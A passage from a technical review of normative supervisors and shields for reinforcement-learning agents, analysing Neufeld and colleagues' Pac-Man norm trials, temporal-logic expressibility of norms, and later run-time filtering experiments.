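The argument for three open directions wrongly assumes that each ghost blocks only one direction. The range rule forbids every cell within one step of a scared ghost, so a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man can block two. In the trapped state from the previous section, Pac-Man is at (2,3) and the scared ghosts are at (3,3) and (1,4). If the cell to the north is also open, Pac-Man has three open directions but no compliant action. The first ghost makes East and Stop forbidden. West leads to (1,3) and North to (2,4), and both cells are one step from the second ghost.

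This can happen only where four open cells form a square, so the result is correct for a maze whose passages are all one cell wide. With four open directions, the argument holds everywhere. One ghost must stand next to Pac-Man to rule out Stop, and that ghost blocks only one direction. The other ghost can block at most two of the remaining three. The gap seems to have made no difference in practice, since the violation records from the vegan games contain only the two kinds of position that Neufeld and colleagues describe.

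### What the proofs take for granted

All these results assume that the reported facts are true. If the agent reports a ghost in the wrong cell, the supervisor draws conclusions that are correct for the reported state, which differs from the actual one.

Correct facts are not always enough either. Neufeld and colleagues describe a case in which Pac-Man and a ghost enter the cell of a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost is not scared when Pac-Man chooses his move, so the supervisor allows it. The game then makes the ghost scared before determining who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. He has broken no rule in the norm base, but anyone watching would say he had broken the vegan rule.

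The proofs also cover only one step at a time. For example, suppose Pac-Man is in a dead-end corridor whose cells are numbered from 0 at the closed end. He is in cell 1, and a scared ghost in cell 3 is walking towards him at one cell per step. The supervisor forbids cell 2, which is next to the ghost, but allows him to wait or retreat to cell 0. If he waits, the ghost reaches cell 2, and only the retreat is still compliant. The ghost then reaches cell 1, and both waiting and moving towards the exit are forbidden. If he retreats at once, he ends up in the same position. Every choice before the last was compliant, but the violation was already unavoidable when the ghost entered the corridor.

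Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite Governatori and Rotolo's earlier proof that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising, even if this means giving up its goal. They address the weakness by adding norms against entering dangerous cells while a ghost is near. They concede that a designer may not always be able to write such norms, and that a mechanism for planning ahead would be better.

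### Shields

A shield does its planning before the agent starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers first specify what must never happen, using linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL describes sequences of states by adding operators such as *next*, *until*, *always* and *eventually* to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A typical safety requirement is always(¬danger), which is true of a sequence if no state in it is dangerous.

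Reactive synthesis then produces the shield. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an uncontrollable environment sets some of the formula's variables and the system sets the rest. The task is to construct a system that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. In Pac-Man, the environment would control the ghosts' moves.

For a safety requirement, the program works backwards from every position in which the requirement is already broken. It adds every position from which the ghosts can force Pac-Man into this set whatever move he makes, and repeats this until the set stops growing. All other positions are safe, and the shield allows only moves that keep Pac-Man in them. In the dead-end example, the set grows from the trapped position to the earlier ones, in which the ghost is two and three cells from the closed end. The shield would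 therefore keep Pac-Man out of the corridor while a scared ghost could follow him in, provided he had a safe alternative.

A shield can either give the agent only safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Neufeld describes the supervisor's filtering as very similar to the first type, *pre-shielding*.

An agent that starts in a safe position is guaranteed to stay in safe positions, as long as the environment does nothing that the model excludes. If the starting position is not safe, no such shield exists. Jansen and colleagues developed a less strict, probabilistic version. As Neufeld describes it, this version uses a simplified model of the environment and its adversaries to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a violation later, and blocks the riskiest actions.

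Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They consider the effort worthwhile. Their shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every scenario they tried, and learned better in most. The normative supervisor needs no such model, but it cannot detect the trap in the corridor.

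### Can temporal logic express a norm?

An obvious proposal would be to write the norms in LTL and use a shield instead of a supervisor. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, gave reasons to doubt that this works. The argument rests on a set of five norms, which Neufeld states with letters in place of the acts. Read as rules about data collection, they are:

1. Collecting personal data is forbidden.
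2. With a court order, collecting personal data is permitted.
3. Destroying the data makes up for collecting it illegally.
4. Collecting medical data is forbidden.
5. Anyone permitted to collect personal data is also permitted to collect medical data.

Governatori begins with a translation he calls naive but intuitive, in which "forbidden" becomes "never happens" and "permitted" becomes "eventually happens". This goes wrong, so he repairs it by making the permissions exceptions to the bans and using a special operator that accepts a sequence of events in which someone breaks the first ban but makes amends.

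The fifth norm is still a problem because it now reads eventually(personal) → eventually(medical). Someone who illegally collects personal data and then destroys it makes the first half true, so the formula requires them to collect medical data at some point, although they never had permission to collect anything.

Neufeld reports a related objection from later work. If "p is obligatory" means always(p), it implies that p is true now. When someone violates the obligation, p is false, which contradicts always(p). Anything follows from a contradiction, so a person who has broken one duty would be free to do whatever they liked. But a contrary-to-duty obligation has to guide people who have broken a duty.

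*Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* (2016) replies that these problems come only from the translation. Reading "obligatory" as "always true" fails, as one would expect, but standard LTL can still specify exactly which sequences of events satisfy Governatori's norms. For the data example, one could write

always(medical → court order) ∧ always((personal ∧ ¬court order) → eventually(destroy))

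This accepts anyone who has a court order, collects nothing, or collects personal data illegally and later destroys it. It does not require anyone to collect medical data.

The reply achieves its aim, but according to Neufeld, Governatori had already granted that one could examine all possible sequences and write formulas for the acceptable ones. The objection was that somebody must first work out which sequences are acceptable. For example, the fifth norm does not appear in the formula above because I had to combine it with the second norm by hand to find that a court order also covers medical data.

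If a legislator repealed the fifth norm, someone would have to derive the formula again. Governatori takes representing a norm to mean stating the rule itself, whereas in the reply it means describing the behaviour that the rules allow.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, on which a chapter of Neufeld's dissertation draws, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no LTL operator can express "p is obligatory when q" so that a sequence satisfies the formula exactly when it complies with the norm. If such an operator existed, the formula would be true of any sequence that complies with the obligation. Its negation would have to express "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No sequence can violate a permission, so the same sequence would also satisfy the negation, which is impossible.

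The proof works because compliance differs from truth. A driver who stops complies both with a rule that requires stopping and with a rule that makes stopping optional. The argument does not depend on time, so it applies to any logic in which exactly one of a formula and its negation is true of a sequence. It does require that negating the formula negates the norm, and someone who only wants to describe compliant behaviour can reject that requirement.

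Other work extends the logic. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) starts from a temporal logic with a single past and a branching future, and adds conditions for violation, deadlines, repair and punishment. A violation can then activate another norm without contradicting the first. Restraining bolts avoid the problem in another way, by attaching a separate reward or penalty to each temporal formula during training.

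### Synthesising formulas from norms

Where LTL can describe compliant behaviour, a theorem prover can work out the description. Neufeld's method takes a norm base in defeasible deontic logic and the set of labels that a state can have. It treats each combination of labels as the facts and runs the theorem prover SPINdle. A combination is bad if something is obligatory but SPINdle cannot show that it holds. The resulting formula requires the agent never to enter a state with a bad combination.

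One of Neufeld's examples has the norm that electricity should be saved when a room is empty, and the constitutive norm that having the lights off counts as saving it. The labels "on" and "empty" give four combinations. Only the combination with both labels violates the norm, so the method returns always(¬(on ∧ empty)). The prover resolves exceptions, priorities and constitutive norms, and a shield could then enforce this formula.

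Neufeld proves that a sequence satisfies the formula exactly when it contains no violation, provided the norms refer only to state labels or to terms defined by them. But the printed formula lists only the labels that are present in a bad state, so the proof fails in one direction. For example, if the norm is that the light must be on in an empty room, the bad combination is "empty" without "on". The printed formula is then always(¬empty), which also excludes empty rooms with the light on. Adding the absent labels gives always(¬(empty ∧ ¬on)) and repairs both the formula and the proof.

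The method has to try every combination of labels, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of labels. Ten labels give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Neufeld points out that the program needs to run only once, before training, and can leave out labels that no norm mentions. But it must run again whenever the norms change. The supervisor doesn't have to try every combination because it reasons only about the agent's current state.

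Actions are also hard to express because the formulas refer only to states. Neufeld describes an action by the conditions before and after it, so stopping at a red light becomes driving ∧ next(¬driving). This works only if the description fits every case of the action and no other action. Sounding the horn at a driver who swerves into your lane does not meet that condition. The description swerve ∧ next(¬swerve) misses cases where the other driver ignores the horn and includes cases where they correct their course without hearing one.

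The method does not work at all for contrary-to-duty obligations, at least the sub-ideal ones. *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (AIhub, 2025) gives the example of a car that must always keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and must slow down if the one behind comes closer. A formula that requires the distance at all times becomes false once the other vehicle comes within ten metres, and stays false whether or not the car slows down, so it no longer distinguishes the better response from the worse one.

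The formula could instead accept every sequence in which the agent makes up for its violations. Neufeld proves that either choice makes one of the two norms redundant, as long as the first duty does not interact with other norms and the second has no back-up duty of its own. If the formula requires full compliance, deleting the second duty changes nothing, because the situation it covers never arises. If the formula accepts amends, the same is true of the first duty, because the agent may break it whenever it fulfils the second. In the gentle murder example, a formula that requires full compliance gives no guidance once the agent has murdered, and one that accepts amends allows any number of gentle murders.

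Neufeld illustrates this with a small grid game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore on the way to a market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if he is in one, he must negotiate with the bandits by handing over his goods. Under the full-compliance formula, he can never leave the area around his home, because every route crosses a dangerous area. Under the weaker formula, his best route goes through both dangerous areas, although he could avoid one. Neufeld worked out these routes by hand because the shielding software available at the time was not ready for this.

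## Game trials with prohibitions

The proofs do not establish how often a supervised agent breaks a norm in play or how much the norms reduce its performance. Neufeld and colleagues measured both in two rounds of Pac-Man trials. In 2021 they trained the agent on 100 games and tested each combination of policy and norms on another 100. In 2022 they trained it on 250 games and tested each combination on 1,000. These early results come from one small maze, and only a few run-time trials have followed.

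### The vegan rule with and without the supervisor

The trials used three policies. The random agent picks moves by chance. The "safe" policy has a single ghost feature and avoids all ghosts, and the "hungry" policy has separate ghost features and hunts scared ghosts. None of the three learned anything about the vegan rule, which came only from the supervisor during the test games.

In the table, the ghost columns give the average number of ghosts that Pac-Man ate per game, blue and orange together.

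| Norms | Policy | Won, 2021 | Score, 2021 | Ghosts, 2021 | Won, 2022 | Score, 2022 | Ghosts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | – | – | 0% | −445 | 0.014 |
| None | Safe | 88% | 1189 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 1208 | 0.067 |
| None | Hungry | 87% | 1504 | 1.70 | 90.9% | 1608 | 1.74 |
| Vegan | Random | – | – | – | 0% | −449 | 0.003 |
| Vegan | Safe | 89% | 1193 | 0.03 | 91.4% | 1217 | 0.020 |
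| Vegan | Hungry | 92% | 1212 | 0.00 | 90.7% | 1210 | 0.043 |

The hungry policy is a demanding test of the supervisor because it has learned to do what the rule forbids. In the 2022 trial, the supervisor cut the number of ghosts the policy ate from 1.74 per game to 0.043, and the agent won about as often as before.

Its average score fell by 398 points. The ghosts it no longer ate, worth 200 points each, account for 339 of these. The other 60 or so probably come from detours and delays, since the filtered agent often has to take its second or third choice. Neufeld and colleagues say that the agent's performance did not suffer apart from the lost ghost points, which is true of winning and nearly true of the score.

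The safe policy ate few ghosts even without the supervisor, and it scored about the same as the supervised hungry policy. For this one rule, a designer could have produced similar behaviour by hiding from the learner which ghosts were scared. The supervisor did lower the safy policy's count, from 0.067 ghosts per game to 0.020. But the unsupervised count was made up of 7 blue ghosts and 60 orange ones in 1,000 games, which is odd because the policy has no feature for colour. Neufeld and colleagues do not comment on the imbalance, so I would not put much weight on the size of this effect.

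The random agent ate fewer ghosts than the supervised hungry agent, and it lost every game. Presumably it rarely survived long enough to eat a power pellet, which an agent must do before it can eat ghosts. A low ghost count is therefore weak evidence of compliance when an agent plays badly.

Nothing in the game makes eating ghosts wrong, either. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that, under the same rule, Pac-Man's behaviour is presumably ethical only insofar as he does not eat ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the game offers limited opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. The trials measure whether the supervisor enforces the rule it has, so an arbitrary rule is enough.

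### What 100 games can show

In the 2021 trial, the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts, which Neufeld and colleagues reported as full compliance. But an agent that ate a ghost in 3 per cent of its games would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of playing 100 games without eating one, so such a run is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

In the larger trial, the agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. It must have eaten at least two in one game, because the highest score was 1708 and a game with only one ghost eaten cannot exceed 1570. The share of games with a violation was therefore a little under 4.3 per cent. At a rate of 4 per cent, the chance of playing 100 games without a violation would be less than one in fifty.

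Bad luck in the second trial or good luck in the first may not fully explain the difference. The policy in the 2022 trial had trained for two and a half times as many games, so it was a different agent. Because Neufeld and colleagues changed both the amount of training and the number of test games, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

The underlying policy affects how many ghosts a supervised agent eats. With the same norm base and filter, the supervised safe agent ate 20 ghosts in 1,000 games and the supervised hungry agent ate 43, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A likely reason is that the hungry agent's Q-values still include the 200 points for eating a scared ghost, so it walks towards the ghost until the supervisor stops it two cells away. It then tends to stay nearby, where the other ghost can cut off its retreat.

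The differences in games won are mostly noise. For an agent that wins about 90 per cent of the time, the result of a 100-game test can easily be off by 6 percentage points, and that of a 1,000-game test by about 2. The rise from 87 to 92 per cent in 2021 and the gain of almost one point that Neufeld and colleagues mention for the safe policy in 2022 are both within these margins.

These margins cover only chance variation between games. Training also involves chance, so a second agent trained in the same way would have somewhat different Q-values. Neufeld and colleagues appear to have tested one trained agent for each policy, so the trials do not show how much the results would vary between agents.

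### An agent that learned the rule from examples

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, had already produced a vegan Pac-Man by another method. Their agent has to infer the rule from examples of good play, since it never receives the rule in writing.

The researchers would have preferred examples from people, but for simplicity they recorded 100 demonstrations from an agent trained on the normal game with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. To imitate human error, they made the agent choose a random action 3 per cent of the time.

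They then applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. It assigned weights, in thousandths, of 2.84 to eating a pellet, 55.07 to winning, −970.59 to eating a ghost and −234.34 to losing. By this estimate, eating a ghost is about four times as bad as losing the game. They trained a *constraint policy* on these inferred rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a separate *reward policy* on the game's normal points.

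The agent uses both policies. At each step, a component called the orchestrator chooses which of them makes the next move. The orchestrator is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options, sees how well its choice turned out, and learns which option suits which situation. According to a longer preprint by Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, the only thing it observes about the situation is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each move from state s to state s′, it receives the reward

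λ [ R_C + γ V_C(s′) ] + (1 − λ) [ R_R + γ V_R(s′) ]

Here R_C is the inferred reward for the move and R_R is the game's own reward. V_C(s′) and V_R(s′) are the expected future rewards from the new state under the constraint policy and the reward policy, and γ is the discount factor. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the orchestrator always uses the reward policy, and at 1 it always uses the constraint policy.

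Between these extremes, the behaviour changes abruptly. The agent eats many ghosts when λ is 0.215 or less and almost none when it is above 0.22. At moderate values above the threshold, the orchestrator learns to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost is scared and the reward policy the rest of the time. This makes sense because the rule can be broken only during the 40 frames that a power pellet keeps the ghosts scared.

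One could also combine the two goals earlier, by adding the rewards or mixing the demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues combined finished policies because an observer can then see which policy chose each move. Neufeld and colleagues reply that identifying the policy does not justify the move. An observer who knows that the constraint policy chose East still does not know which norm ruled out North, and it is not clear how the method would stay transparent with a more complicated set of norms.

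Neufeld and colleagues compare their agent with averages of 0.03 ghosts and 1268.5 points per game, which the constraint policy achieved playing alone for 100 games. The blended agent's results appear only in a graph. In the 2022 trial, the supervised agents ate 0.020 and 0.043 ghosts per game and scored 1217 and 1210 points.

The comparison doesn't show which method is better. Three ghosts in 100 games are compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1 to almost 9 ghosts per 100 games. The learned policy could lead by 50 to 60 points because it trained with the rule and could plan its route accordingly. The lead could also be chance, since a loss scores at least 1,000 points less than a win, and a few more or fewer losses in 100 games would produce such a gap.

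A more useful comparison would be with an agent trained with a penalty for eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues didn't test one, although their main objection was to writing norms into the reward. Noothigattu and colleagues built one to generate their demonstrations and say that it played well while avoiding ghosts as much as possible, but they report no figures for it. I expect a large penalty to work about as well as the supervisor for a single rule that never changes, but the supervisor should have an advantage when someone wants to change the rule.

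### Revising the norms after a violation

Nearly all the forced violations recorded in the vegan games happened in one of the two traps from the proof, between two scared ghosts. The other trap, a dead end with a ghost at the exit, occurred only once in 2,000 games.

One response is to relax the norms, which Neufeld and colleagues did by deleting the ban on eating the orange ghost from the vegan norm base, where each ghost has a separate ban. They called the result "vegetarian" and left the hungry policy unchanged. A single blue ghost cannot block both ends of a corridor, so the dead end is the only one of the two kinds of trap that remains.

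| Norms | Won, 2021 | Score, 2021 | Blue / orange ghosts, 2021 | Won, 2022 | Score, 2022 | Blue / orange ghosts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 94% | 1414 | 0.01 / 0.79 | 89.3% | 1344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian with "avoid" rule | 87% | 1336 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 90.1% | 1361 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, cautious | – | – | – | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | – | – | – | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

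Once allowed to eat orange ghosts, the agent ate an average of 0.79 per game. It ate only one blue ghost in the 100 games of the 2021 trial. Neufeld and colleagues traced this to the power-pellet case from the previous section, in which a ghost becomes scared at the moment Pac-Man runs into it.

Their 2021 paper compares this case to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that the act is unethical. Their 2022 paper compares it to an agent that commits itself to an act it believes to be compliant, after which the circumstances change. I find the second comparison better because Pac-Man's information was correct when he chose, and his norm base contained nothing about ghosts that were about to become scared.

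The violation records cannot have shown this case, because a compliant action was available. The evidence must have come from elsewhere, such as the fuller log of the reasoner's conclusions or the number of ghosts eaten. Such a case could go unnoticed in an application where nobody counts harmful outcomes separately.

Neufeld and colleagues concluded that Pac-Man might be unable to comply at four places in the maze, and they wrote a norm to keep him away from them. The "avoid" rule, ⇒O ¬enter(pacman, danger), forbids him to enter danger. Constitutive norms define the dangerous places and when a ghost is near enough to matter, and a further rule for each action translates the ban into a move:

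inNorthRange(danger), ghostNearDanger, O(¬enter) ⇒O ¬North

Pac-Man may not go north if there is a dangerous place to the north, a ghost is near that place, and entering danger is forbidden. With this rule added, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 100 games.

That result is weak evidence for the rule, since the difference is between one ghost and none. The 1,000-game trial adds no evidence, because the agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the rule. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that this was due to the longer training. The part of the maze with the dead end contains no food pellets, so a good player has no reason to go there.

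They would keep the rule anyway, as additional security against a rare event, and it did not noticeably affect the score.

The badly trained agent exposed a gap in the norm base within 100 games, while the better one did not run into it in 1,000. Neufeld and colleagues therefore recommend preliminary tests with a poorly performing agent to understand how the norms, the agent and the environment interact. A norm base may look complete with one policy only because that policy never visits the states that would expose its gaps.

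None of this required retraining, which supports the claim that the norms are easy to change. But someone still had to study the logs, work out the cause and write the new rules by hand. Neufeld and colleagues leave automating this process to future research.

### Obeying the norm and losing the game

The same "avoid" rule could solve the vegan problem completely, because if Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts never become scared and he cannot eat them. Neufeld and colleagues tried two versions of this idea. Both used the hungry policy and dropped the condition that a ghost must be near. The "cautious" norm base treats the two cells with power pellets as dangerous, while the "over-cautious" one extends this to regions of 3 by 4 cells around them.

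Both worked, in that Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games. The over-cautious agent also lost every game, because the forbidden regions contain food pellets and Pac-Man has to eat all the food to win. Neufeld and colleagues had intended this, and the test confirmed that the supervisor puts the norms before the agent's purpose, even when the agent can't win as a result. They point out that whether this is desirable depends on the application.

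With the cautious norm base, Pac-Man won only 13.9 per cent of the games, even though he can win without power pellets because they do not count as food. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for the low win rate.

One problem is that the policy's value estimates don't change when the supervisor blocks its best move. Suppose the nearest remaining food pellet lies just beyond a power pellet. The policy estimates the value of a move partly from the distance to the nearest food, so going straight on has the highest Q-value, but the supervisor removes that action. Turning back would increase the distance, while stopping leaves it unchanged, so Stop may well have the next-best Q-value. If Pac-Man stops, he is in the same cell at the next time step with the same estimates and the same ban, so he stops again.

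Pac-Man cannot leave this loop on his own, because his training is over and his Q-function is fixed. He stays in place, losing a point per step, until a ghost comes close enough to change the estimated values of his actions. By then he may be trapped. An agent trained with the ban would have learned to take another route, if there was one.

The other reason is that the ban changes the shape of the maze. A forbidden cell in a corridor is effectively a wall with a dead end on each side, so the two power pellets create the four new dead ends that Neufeld and colleagues count. When Pac-Man goes into one for food and a ghost follows, his only escape is across the power pellet. Eating it would make the ghost harmless, but the supervisor doesn't allow it, so the ghost catches him.

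As in the dead-end example from the previous section, every step into the trap is compliant. The Q-values account for future rewards, but only for a future in which the corridor is open, and the supervisor checks only the next move, so neither keeps Pac-Man from entering.

The lack of foresight that makes Pac-Man lose the game here also causes the forced violations in the ordinary vegan games, where he ends up eating a ghost.

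Neufeld and colleagues see the stuck agent as a good reason to train agents on the task and the norms together. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, published a few months before their 2022 article, had already taken this approach. Alcaraz has since also placed the reasoner inside the training loop.

### Later run-time trials

Run-time filtering itself has had fewer new trials. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) kept the Pac-Man framework but replaced its theorem prover with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy a list of rules. They wrote the norms as *weak constraints*, which the solver may break for a penalty, and it returns the sets with the lowest penalty.

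Hatschka and colleagues also trained their agent on 250 games and had it play 1,000. Under the vegan rule it won 91.2 per cent of them, scored 1217 on average and ate 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 for the original supervisor. The new version was also faster. They conclude that it avoided ghosts better under both the vegan and the vegetarian norms.

Neither comparison is strong. Chance could easily account for the difference between 31 ghosts and 43. For the vegetarian norms, Hatschka and colleagues took the original supervisor's figures from the 100-game trial, in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. He ate none in the original supervisor's 1,000-game trial, and one under the new supervisor. They also suggest that their agent won less often than the 94 per cent of the small trial because it loses some games to avoid eating ghosts. Compared with the 89.3 per cent of the larger trial,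 its win rate needs no such explanation.

The new trial adds an independent check, since a different logic and a different solver produced nearly the same behaviour. This suggests that the remaining violations come from the game and from filtering one move at a time. Hatschka and colleagues list the power-pellet case and the trap between two ghosts as situations where their own agent may still eat a ghost.

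A trial from September 2026 adds some lookahead to the filter. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) used defeasible deontic logic to constrain a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is off limits unless the arm has earned permission to use it.

The arm chooses its pushes with a planner instead of a table of Q-values. Before each push, the planner builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long, and a learned model predicts where each push would leave the cube. The planner discards pushes whose predicted result is illegal and selects a plan. The arm carries out the first push of that plan, and then the planner plans again.

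Each version of the agent completed 400 runs. With the legal constraints, the cube stayed out of illegal cells in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as without them. Even when the agent looked ahead, violations remained far above the Pac-Man figures, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Part of the problem was that the planner receives only a camera image and the arm's own position, so it has to estimate where the cube is and where it will go. When Waldner and colleagues added a safety margin for this uncertainty, the share of lawful runs rose to 88.7 per cent. Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost, so the game trials could not have revealed perception errors.

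## Tests with exceptions, broken duties and conflicting norms

The vegan and vegetarian norm bases contain only prohibitions. Neufeld expects a normative supervisor to also handle permissions that override prohibitions, duties that conflict, states in which every action is a violation, and duties that arise from a violation. There are fewer tests of these abilities than of prohibitions, and some consist of a single state or a single game.

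### Permissions that follow a violation

Neufeld and colleagues wrote two norm bases in which breaking the vegan rule changes what Pac-Man may do for the rest of the game. Under "all-or-nothing", he must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one he may eat any of them. Under "switch", once he has eaten a ghost he may eat only ghosts of that colour.

Both norm bases need a memory. The front-end translator normally rebuilds the facts at every move, and the current position does not reveal whether Pac-Man ate a ghost earlier. Neufeld and colleagues therefore added *persistent facts*, which the translator keeps until the game ends. The fact violatedBlue appears when the supervisor records that Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost, violatedOrange does the same for orange, and violated holds if either of them does. The permissions are defeaters that depend on these facts. For the blue ghost they are

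all-or-nothing: violated ⇝O eat(blue)  
switch: violatedBlue ⇝O eat(blue)

and the orange ghost has matching rules.

Before the first violation, the condition of each defeater is false, so the prover discards the defeater and derives the ban on eating. Once the condition holds, the defeater opposes the ban. No rule supporting the ban is stronger than the defeater, so the prover can no longer derive the ban. The bans on particular moves depend on the ban on eating, so they also lapse, and the agent can hunt ghosts again.

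The table compares the two norm bases with the plain vegan rule. Each row covers 1,000 games with the hungry policy.

| Norm base | Won | Score | Blue / orange ghosts per game | Ghosts in total | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1210 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 43 | – |
| All-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1232 | 0.048 / 0.049 | 97 | 55 |
| Switch | 90.6% | 1216 | 0.025 / 0.043 | 68 | 57 |

No game had more than one violation, so Pac-Man ate the remaining ghosts, 42 under all-or-nothing and 11 under switch, with permission. The gap is plausible because Pac-Man can eat each ghost only once per power pellet. Under switch, he must reach the other pellet before he can use his permission. Under all-or-nothing, he can go after the other ghost at once, and in the usual trap it is right beside him.

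Neufeld and colleagues report a significantly higher rate of violations than in the plain vegan trial. By their account, the reward for a rare violation has little effect on the learner, but permission to keep eating ghosts brings in enough reward to affect it. Pac-Man then gets into more and more situations where he cannot avoid eating a ghost.

The rise may be due to chance. For counts of rare, independent events, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. This is about 10 both for 43 and 55 and for 43 and 57, and the observed differences are 12 and 14. Chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about one time in four and one time in six, respectively. The two permission trials combined had a violation in 5.6 per cent of 2,000 games, against at most 4.3 per cent in the plain trial. That gap is about 1.5 standard deviations,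 which is still compatible with chance.

There is also reason to expect no rise in violations. Until Pac-Man eats his first ghost, the defeaters are inactive and the supervisor filters exactly as it does under the plain vegan rule. Every recorded violation was the first ghost eaten in a game, so a permission that begins afterwards cannot have caused it within the same game. The permission could have had an effect only if the agent kept learning from one test game to the next, but Neufeld and colleagues describe their supervisor as filtering a policy that has finished training.

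They conclude that designers should consider using the reasoner during training, for example by withholding the reward for a violation. That advice makes sense whatever caused the rise. An agent trained under all-or-nothing could learn that one violation gives it access to up to three more ghosts, worth up to 600 points in total.

### A permission that leads to another

In the merchant game, Neufeld tested a longer chain of exceptions. The merchant must be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly, and both cutting down a tree and picking up wood count as deforestation. But a merchant who has no wood may pick some up, and whenever he may pick up wood, he may also cut it. With the supervisor attached, the trained merchant cut and collected the first wood he came to, went on collecting ore, and left all the other trees alone, as the norms require.

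This test used the method that checks each action in turn by adding it to the theory as a fact. Here that method runs into a difficulty, because the permission is about picking up wood while the duty is about being environmentally friendly. From the fact that the merchant picks up wood, the prover would derive deforestation and report a violation in spite of the permission. Neufeld's solution is to add the action as a defeasible conclusion, ⇒C pickup, and to let the permission block it:

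P(pickup) ⇝C ¬pickup

The prover can then no longer show that the merchant picks up the wood, so it derives no deforestation.

This solution permits too much. If the prover cannot show that the merchant picks up the wood, it cannot derive any other consequence of the act either. If the wood belonged to someone and another norm forbade theft, the permission would also prevent the prover from detecting the theft, although it was meant only as an exception to the environmental norm. The merchant's norm base contains no such second norm, so the test could not expose the problem.

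### Standing still while eating a ghost

The "passive vegan" norm base adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to the vegan rule. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must stand still while he does it:

eat ⇒O Stop

Neufeld and colleagues tested this norm base on a single state and report no game statistics for it, because win rates and ghost counts would not easily show its effect. They took the trapped state described earlier from the violation records of the vegan games and submitted it to the supervisor again. Under the vegan rule, East, West and Stop had tied, and the supervisor had returned all three. With the new rule, it returned only Stop.

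The change comes from the lesser-evil ranking, which assumes a duty to perform each action in turn and counts the rules that this defeats. Assuming a duty to go east, go west or stop defeats the ban on eating. Going east or west also conflicts with the duty to stand still, so stopping breaks one norm, while going east or west breaks two. The supervisor still records the state as a violation.

The rules printed in the 2022 article do not quite produce this result. They derive a *duty* to eat from the assumed duty to go east, whereas the new rule applies only if Pac-Man *does* eat, and in this logic a duty does not imply its own fulfilment. Neufeld's dissertation supplies the missing step with rules such as

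scared(ghost), inEastRange, O(East) →C eat

which treat the assumed duty as if Pac-Man had carried it out.

A single state is weak evidence, and this one was an easy case. The three actions were tied, so any additional rule favouring one of them would have broken the tie. A harder case would set the duty to stand still against another norm. Suppose a norm base contains two prohibitions on eating the blue ghost, to give that norm extra weight, and Pac-Man can only stand still and eat the blue ghost or move and eat the orange one. Either choice breaks two norms, and it is unclear which the designer would prefer.

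The supervisor's answer depends only on the state and the norm base. Neufeld and colleagues could therefore easily have collected more evidence by resubmitting all of the dozens of violations recorded in the vegan trials.

Neufeld also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in a complete game. The merchant is forbidden to be in dangerous areas, but if bandits attack him in one, he must negotiate. Because the supervisor restricts actions and the ban concerns a place, Neufeld added constitutive norms by which moving in any direction counts as entering danger when the next cell in that direction is dangerous.

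The merchant entered the first dangerous area, which he could not avoid, unloaded his goods when the bandits attacked, and later took the safe route when he had a choice. The game has no randomness, so one run shows what this merchant does on this map. It does not show how he would do on a map where a safe-looking turn leads to a place with only dangerous exits.

### Two rules of equal strength

In the tests so far, the designer had already decided which norm should prevail. If nobody has decided, the proof condition determines the outcome. Take two defeasible rules with no ranking between them:

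r: ⇒O North  
s: ⇒O ¬North

Only a stronger rule can defeat an applicable counter-argument. Here the two rules oppose each other and neither is stronger, so the proofs of a duty to go north and of a ban on it both fail, as in the example of the ambulance at the park.

The filter removes only actions the prover has shown to be forbidden, so North remains. The other actions remain too, because no duty to go north rules them out. The policy then chooses by Q-value as if neither norm existed. The supervisor records no violation because the compliant set is not empty.

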